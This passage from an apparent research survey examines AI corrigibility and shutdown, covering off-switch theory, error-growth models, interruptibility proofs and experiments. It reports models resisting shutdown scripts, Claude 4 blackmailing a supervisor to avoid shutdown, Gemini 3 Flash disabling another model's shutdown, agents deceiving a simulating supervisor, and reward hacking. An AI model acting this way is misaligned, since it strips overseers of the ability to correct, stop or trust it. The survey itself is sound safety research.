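Freedman and Gleave varied the assumptions of the off-switch game and suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Small changes to the game were enough to make an agent fail the strict definition, but the agents that failed usually paused, waited for more information or did something else cautious. They were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected.

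This argument concerns M more than e. A robot that stays on after a shutdown order but drops the rejected task has disobeyed, so it fails Carey and Everitt's test, but it may do hardly any harm. That depends on the robot trusting the person, since a robot that thought the order was a mistake would have no reason to drop the task. Freedman and Gleave called for a definition of "sufficiently corrigible" and for bounds on the chance of catastrophe, but offered neither.

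### The basin of attraction

A small lapse matters less if the agent helps to correct it. Christiano (2017) argued in the post *Corrigibility* that a sufficiently corrigible agent will. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of human preferences will pass on the distortion. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like it to know them better.

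Christiano concluded that designers only need to get an agent close enough to corrigible that its own efforts, together with theirs, correct the remaining errors. He called the region that is close enough a broad basin of attraction, and compared an AI in it to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

The argument is about agents that try to satisfy the overseer's present wishes, including the wish to stay in control. Christiano thought an agent wouldn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people who press an off button want the machine to turn off, and that more capable agents would predict this better. He didn't extend the claim to an agent that obeys only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals. A slight difference in goals could make that agent an adversary.

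He also made two large concessions. First, some small changes to a corrigible mind would certainly make it stop being corrigible, so designers have to build agents whose likely successors stay corrigible. Second, if an agent has to learn corrigibility, the learning can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and corrigibility does not protect against that failure.

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. An agent that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist changes that would interfere with the cure. Harms expected an almost-corrigible agent with no such competing goal to help its developers correct it. But Harms also thought that most goals favour resisting correction, which could make the agent less corrigible, and didn't know which effect would be stronger. Harms later added a note that the basin metaphor was flawed. One commenter agreed that the metaphor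 overstates the advantage but thought a weaker and less reliable advantage was still important.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

Much of this dispute is about the size of one number. Suppose each generation of an agent inherits k times the previous generation's error, and that building it adds a new error b:

$$x_{n+1} = k\,x_n + b$$

If k is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − k) regardless of where it started. If k is exactly 1, the error grows linearly, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect k to be below 1, while Harms's opposing force is a reason to expect k to be above 1.

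For the warehouse robot, let the error be the number of days of reward it would give up to avoid a correction. The error starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.01 with each new generation.

| Generation | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 23 |

If disconnecting the button takes a full day, a robot with an error below 1 leaves it connected. Generation 18 disconnects it when k = 1.1, but no generation does when k = 0.8.

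A k below 1 doesn't always keep the robot safe. At k = 0.99 the error settles at 0.01/0.01 = 1, which uses up the robot's whole margin. If the basin has an edge, k must also depend on the error. Suppose k is 0.8 for errors below 0.3 and 1.1 above that. The robot's error can stay at 0.05 for a thousand generations, but if one careless redesign adds 0.3 instead of the usual 0.01, the error jumps to 0.34 and grows from then on.

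Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out a case in which k can exceed 1. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues had shown that the ability to rewrite itself does no harm to a perfect optimizer. Tětek and colleagues gave the agent a planning error of ε, measured from the start. By step t, the value it can expect to lose from then on may be as high as

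$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This worst case corresponds to k = 1/γ with no new error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step could lose the entire value of 10 it might have earned by step 67. The cause is the same as for the robot that disconnected its button on day 23. The growth disappears if the planning error, measured anew at every step, stays below ε.

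In this model, an agent with wrong goals or beliefs but perfect planning never changes itself in a way that looks worse to it, so its possible loss stays constant. With the same γ and an error of 0.01 in each step's utility, the loss is at most 0.2 at any time. The agent doesn't improve either, because it protects its mistaken goal as carefully as it would a correct one. (Hudson's transformed goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, with a separate penalty for incorrigible successors.) The model's results are only weak evidence against Christiano's argument, because Tětek and colleagues assumed that nobody can correct the agent. But they do show that finding that an agent plans well at the start doesn't ensure that k stays at or below 1.

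### Errors that testing doesn't reveal

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that developers can only correct what they can detect. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but have to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The shipbuilders soon fix every leak that shows up on the lake. After that, they learn almost nothing from more lake tests and need a theory of storms and rust.

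An AI faces its hardest test after it has run several large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. If it behaved well out of habit, for instance, it may drop the habit after examining it. The AI can't easily warn its developers, because it too is guessing how it will change. When developers see bad behaviour, they usually train against it, which may remove the cause or may only teach the AI to pass their tests. Gillen expects this iterative approach to "run out of fuel" and considers it nearly certain to fail.

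In the recursion, visible and hidden errors have different values of k. Suppose 0.09 of the robot's initial error is visible and halves with each generation, while 0.01 is hidden and grows by 10 percent, and nothing adds new errors. The total falls from 0.10 to 0.019 in five generations, which looks like a basin of attraction. It then rises, passing 0.10 by generation 25 and 1 by generation 49, although the tests have shown practically no error since generation 10.

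The objection is convincing about what tests can prove, but Gillen's near-certainty of failure also requires the hidden errors to be large or to grow. Gillen bases this near-certainty on working through many ways a design could pass every available test and still go wrong later, and admits that looking for flaws this way could exaggerate the risk.

Commenters on the post questioned whether errors would stay hidden. One asked why the AI couldn't report a problem as it starts to run into it, while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this can happen, but thought most such changes would be too sudden, since people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice all at once. The commenter replied that people often take years to change a habit and tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison, likening the developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts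 in time, but pointed out that doubts can also build up unacknowledged until a crisis.

Another commenter argued that the limits of human engineers needn't limit the process, because a more capable AI can do more of the correcting. The process converges as long as people and AI together make net progress on average, which means that k is below 1. The commenter added that the AI's help has to be trustworthy enough for this, at least after people have checked it. That condition is hard to verify for exactly the errors Gillen has in mind.

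### How to find out which side of 1 a system is on

Watching a system's error over time isn't enough to determine k. An error that stays at 0.05 could mean that k is 0.8 and each generation adds 0.01, or that k is 1 and each generation adds nothing. If an accident raised the error, it would return to 0.05 in the first case but not in the second.

A better experiment would plant errors of known size and measure how much of each the next generation inherits. If a robot with an error of 0.05 produces a successor with 0.05, and one with 0.15 produces a successor with 0.13, the slope gives k = 0.8 and the intercept gives a new error of 0.01. The people and AIs making the corrections must not know the planted error, and the final measurement must use tests that nobody used for the corrections, because otherwise the experiment measures k only for visible errors.

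A k near 1 is hard to distinguish from 1. Suppose the error is the share of shutdown orders a robot ignores, and the planted error levels are 5 and 15 percent. Distinguishing a k of 0.95 from 1 with reasonable confidence requires about 28,000 test orders for each successor, and more if successors vary between training runs.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a corrigible agent. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had tested corrigibility as a single goal. The closest evidence comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, in which Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained language models repeatedly on their own answers. In each round, the model acted both as a teacher, which was given a short extra cue such as the word "Excellent", and as a student, which learned to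 match the teacher without it. The updated student then became the teacher for the next round.

The training used only 20 harmful requests, and the original models answered all of them safely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests.

| | Before | After, with the cue "Excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% |
| Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% |

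These results come from the more harmful of two training variants, at roughly the stage where compliance peaked. The models did as well as before on mathematics and instruction-following, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the change. Praise from a simulated user who accepted refusals also raised Qwen's compliance, to as much as 64 percent. A cue not to help left compliance about the same or lowered it. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not raise compliance, but harmless requests that the team selected to raise it did.

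Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift. That would mean k is above 1, but compliance could also rise with k = 1, because the cue pushes in the same direction every round and the errors could add up. The experiment doesn't test Christiano's claim directly, since no overseer corrected the model between rounds and the models weren't trying to stay corrigible. But it shows that a model can start with safe answers and drift a long way without anyone adding a harmful example.

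The effect was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, compliance fell slightly at 0.6 billion parameters and rose by 64 percentage points at 32 billion, perhaps because larger models respond more strongly to a cue. Christiano expected more capable agents to be better at predicting what their overseers want. If both are true, k might rise or fall with capability depending on how developers produce each generation, and a value measured on a small model would poorly predict the value for a large one.

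Developers could at least watch for drift. *SAHOO* (2026) combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's outputs into an index of goal drift. It also checks after each cycle of self-improvement that the system still meets set constraints. In tests on three kinds of task, quality improved while alignment, by these measures, stayed stable. Such an index can catch drift that shows in the answers, like Qwen's, but not a change in how the system would act in a situation it hasn't yet met.

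For those situations, a commenter on Gillen's post suggested another idea from shipbuilding. Engineers can put bolts in warm seawater, which produces ten years of rust in about a month, and then test the bolts' strength. Similarly, researchers could put a contained AI system through many generations of self-modification quickly and measure its error after each one. Gillen replied to a similar proposal that a capable enough AI may recognize the test and behave well until it is over.

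## Whether trained networks meet the conditions of the bounds

Most of the bounds so far require either an error that is small in every situation or an agent that comes close to the best policy for a stated objective. But training a network mainly reduces its average error over the training examples.

### Average error and worst-case error

A small average error does limit how often large errors occur. Suppose the warehouse robot is a neural network that estimates the value of leaving its shutdown button alone and the value of disconnecting it. In each situation, take the larger of its two errors, and let ε be the average of these over the training situations. If the safe option is always better by at least D, the robot can choose wrongly only where its error is at least D/2. Errors that large can't be common when the average is small:

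$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{D}$$

With D = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the robot chooses wrongly in at most 2 percent of training situations. But the mix of situations changes in deployment. If some are up to w times as common there as in training, the bound becomes 2wε/D, which reaches 100 percent at w = 50 with the same numbers. The bound also gives no guarantee if deployment includes a situation that never came up in training, because w is then infinite.

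A small change of layout caused this kind of failure in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds from DeepMind. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. A successful run earns about 40 points. When they then moved the bridge by one cell, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5, because the agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

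If the new layout appeared in one episode in 1,000 and the agent performed perfectly in the rest, its average score would fall from 40 to about 39.9. Nearly all the risk would come from episodes that hardly affect the average. Training on many layouts would help, but only with the kinds of change that designers think to include.

### From a proof about interruptions to deep networks

Researchers have tested one theorem about shutdown on several generations of learning systems. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how a robot could learn from experience without learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The shutdowns roughly halve what the robot earns outside, so it learns an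 unintended preference for staying indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should temporarily override the robot's actions instead of appearing to it as an event in the world. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions then depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of the next action a′ in the next state s′:

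$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the robot will take the best action next, so an override doesn't lower them. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, even if someone forced that action, so it learns lower values for places where interruptions happen.

In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the robot can earn 0.9 per step by staying where nobody interrupts it, worth 1.8 in total. Moving on would earn it 1 per step, worth 2. But if people interrupt it at least half the time in the new place, moving on is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay put. Drawing the next action a′ in Sarsa's update from the robot's own policy, instead of using the forced action, is a small change that fixes this.

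This guarantee holds only in the limit, and its conditions are demanding. The world must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another. The robot must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must shrink on a suitable schedule. The button must also fail sometimes, because a robot that people always stop in some state can't explore what lies beyond it. Under one schedule of failures that the proof allows, the button works 90 percent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99 percent after 10,000. Designers can make the button more reliable from the start, but the robot then explores more slowly.

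Hudson points out that the states also can't include the agent itself or the shutdown signals. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Developers now train most language models with such methods.

Leike and colleagues tested the prediction on deep networks. Their agent had to pass through a corridor where it had a 50 percent chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ended. A button off the direct route disabled the interruptions. A2C, a policy-search method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicts. The difference in the plotted scores was only 4 points, while reaching the goal earns 50.

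Rainbow's success depended on implementation details. Leike and colleagues had to change the code so that the network learned from the action the override forced, not the one it had proposed. They also turned off n-step returns, a standard option that makes the network learn from several real steps at once and so partly from its own policy. With that option on, Rainbow might well have learned to avoid interruptions. They trained 20 copies of each agent and dropped the worst-performing quarter. Dropping copies makes it easier to compare algorithms, but someone assessing safety would want to know what the dropped copies did.

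Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of its own current policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this was the wrong explanation. They proved that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on the equation that it satisfies in the limit, and tested four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under a supervisor who simulates it first |
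|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes | tries to cheat everywhere and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa (uses the policy's own next action) | no | yes | tries to cheat everywhere and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the action taken) | yes | no | works only in the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies (keep whichever policies earn most) | yes | no | behaves in the simulation and cheats in reality |

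The whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores this damage, so no algorithm in the table did the right thing in both tests.

The last column comes from a task in which cheating earns one more point of reward than honest work. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy and stops it if it cheats in the simulation. Only evolution strategies maximized reward, and they did so by deceiving the supervisor, passing the simulation and then cheating. The other two algorithms ignored the supervision, so their behavior revealed the flaw in the reward.

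Even in such a small world, Virtual Sarsa's chance of disabling the off switch rose again late in training, and individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt thought the likely cause was their fixed learning rate, whereas their convergence theorem requires a rate that shrinks.

### Language models in the same worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the DeepMind worlds into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goals or the rewards. In the off-switch world, the visible reward counts every episode, while the hidden safety score leaves out interrupted episodes. The best possible score is about 40.

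| Model | Visible reward | Hidden safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking's apparently perfect interruptibility is hard to interpret, because its written reasoning showed that it had misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when interrupted, wrote that the item "must have been picked up". The GPT models' low scores are just as hard to interpret, since a model that gets lost also scores badly. A better test would explain the tile to the model, vary how much an interruption hinders it, and check whether its route stays the same.

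Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. In one world, a shortcut crosses a tile that loses the model 30 points if a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 points of visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. A model that always took the shortcut would average less than 35 in visible reward, because the goal is worth 50 and the penalty would average 15. This model must therefore have learned to avoid the tile in most episodes with a supervisor. It probably crossed the tile in nearly all the others, because its two scores differ by 15 points.

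In another environment, a boat earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one arrow. They ended with about 22 points of visible reward but close to zero on the hidden score, which measures progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, arguing that a competent model finds a quick source of reward and stops looking. A longer memory, more detailed feedback on each step and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help.

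A simpler explanation for the boat's behaviour is the reward itself. Leike and colleagues had designed the race so that going back and forth earns as much reward as completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training, scored only 24 points. The intended and unintended behaviours thus earned nearly the same reward, and a model that had explored both would have had little reason to prefer the laps. In the lava world, where the visible reward matches the intended goal, training worked well.

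### Whether reward is what a trained network pursues

The bound e/D assumes that the agent nearly maximizes some objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against treating the training reward as that objective. In Turner's account, deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and it isn't a utility function that ranks outcomes. For example, a robot that earns reward for picking up trash develops routines for recognizing trash, seeking it out and putting it away, and these routines needn't represent reward.

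A simple model shows why this matters for the bounds. Suppose the warehouse robot disconnects its button with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and each training update changes z by the average amount

$$G\,p\,(1-p)$$

where G is the value of disconnecting minus the value of leaving the button alone. The factor p is there because training can reinforce an action only when the robot takes it.

For the original robot, without the penalty, G is 9 − 8.2 = 0.8. A perfect optimizer disconnects the button every time. A robot that starts out disconnecting it once in 1,000 tries needs about 1,300 updates before it does so half the time. If it starts at once in a million, it needs about 1.25 million. If it starts out never disconnecting the button, it will not learn to, however much it would gain.

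Safe behaviour develops slowly too. For the patched robot, with its margin of D = 0.1, G is −0.1. If this robot starts by disconnecting the button half the time, its chance of doing so after a large number t of updates is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{1}{D\,t}$$

Training takes about 10,000 updates to reduce the probability of unsafe behaviour to one in 1,000, and about 10 million to reduce it to one in a million. With a tie, G is zero and training never changes the probability. A wide margin is therefore valuable even if the network isn't trying to maximize reward, because the margin determines how fast training removes unsafe behaviour.

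The same model supports a reply to Turner. Training tends to reinforce the actions a network tries that earn more reward, whatever the network pursues internally, so a theorem about incentives still predicts the direction of training. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a stronger objection by the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

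Langlois and Everitt's results support a position between the two. Evolution strategies maximized reward and Q-learning systematically failed to, as the theory predicted from the learning rules' equations. The incentives in a reward function are thus good evidence of what training will encourage, but they don't establish that e is small. Developers have to measure e in the trained network, in the situations where a mistake would matter.

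### Theorems that predict danger

Some theorems suggest that agents will resist shutdown, and whether they apply also depends on how real training works. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies keep options open for most reward functions. Suppose the warehouse robot can settle permanently into sorting, loading, repairing or being shut down. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six, so a patient optimal robot avoids shutdown in the other 18.

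Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory in 2022 to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choices move to a different outcome when someone moves the reward. The four-state example shows why the decision-maker doesn't have to be optimal. If a robot chooses by reward alone, however carelessly, and doesn't otherwise distinguish between the states, it chooses each state equally often over all 24 assignments. It therefore chooses shutdown 25 percent of the time on average. This result holds however large the planning error is, while a guarantee based on indifference can fail with even the smallest error.

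But treating the 24 assignments as equally likely is an assumption about training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nothing in the theorems justifies it. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could mathematically have had these values swapped. That doesn't mean it could easily have happened, since their upbringing didn't pick values at random. Thorstad expects the same to be true of a capable agent with reasonably good training.

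Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller draws the states. One example replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of 97 connected states, which the robot can never leave and where it harmlessly counts sheep. By the same count, the robot now chooses Dreamland for 97 percent of reward assignments. Either the theorem correctly predicts real behaviour and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike and counting states doesn't predict behaviour. Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems concern shutdown and options, and don't show that an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity.

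These objections are convincing against treating the count as a probability, but less so against the simpler argument about a particular reward. The original warehouse robot has a reason to disconnect its button because 9 is more than 8.2, whatever other reward functions would favor. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces a robot that acts on this difference.

### Shutdown tests on language models

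According to Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues ran the most comprehensive test so far of whether models resist shutdown. They asked thirteen language models to solve a series of math problems. The models had to request each problem with a command. Partway through, the researchers told the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

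Clearer instructions reduced this greatly, though not equally for all models:

| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | not reported | not reported | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | not reported | not reported | 2% |

Even at 2 percent, a model would have an 87 percent chance of resisting at least one of 100 independent shutdown orders.

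Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out why it resisted shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. Resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three leading models when the team explained how to shut down, or said the reason for shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them. An agent that cared about its own survival should have resisted replacement more strongly, though one that cared only about the task might welcome a better replacement.

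One commenter on *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* proposed an explanation other than ambiguity. A model may recognize that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not treat this as reason enough to override an explicit instruction. Another commenter replied that the results are what one would expect from a model that follows instructions and protects only its current task. The results don't rule out a general drive for self-preservation that instructions can override. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure how strong an instruction must be to stop a model from resisting shutdown, and whether further training raises that threshold.

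The percentages give a rough estimate of the margin D in units of the temperature T. If a model's choices are random in the way the earlier table of temperatures assumed, the logarithm of its odds of resisting equals the difference in value between resisting and not resisting, divided by T. The first instruction in the table lowered this logarithm by about 6 to 7 for o3, but by only 1 to 2 for Grok 4. The margin therefore depends on both the model and the wording, and a developer who estimated it on o3 would have badly overestimated the effect of the same instruction on Grok 4.

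In most toy models, designers fix the objective and then study what the agent does. Here, a sentence in the prompt changes what the model treats as its objective. The same problem affects attempts to train a theorem's premise into a model. Cullen and colleagues' DReST models had almost no preference about trajectory length, yet still often gave something up to influence shutdown. In Hudson's prompt experiment, the models may simply have been following an instruction.

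Thorstad doesn't think the thirteen-model test is good evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. The test used a single harmless task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions reduced resistance. This is a fair reading of that test, but other experiments have produced worse behaviour. In one that Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

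More recent results also depend on the prompt, but inconsistently. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the importance of the goal from its prompts. Businesses' real prompts almost never contain such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models from shutdown, and Song, who led the team, said their prompts hadn't stressed goals at all. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of positive interactions with.

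Most of the shutdown theorems don't cover an agent that interferes with the shutdown of other agents. An agent can be exactly indifferent to its own shutdown, or have a wide margin in favor of accepting it, and still gain something by keeping another agent running. The fourth condition in *Corrigibility* comes closest, but it concerns agents that the first agent builds, not others it works with. To guarantee against such interference, designers would have to include the other agents' shutdown buttons in the model and check for a margin on each one.
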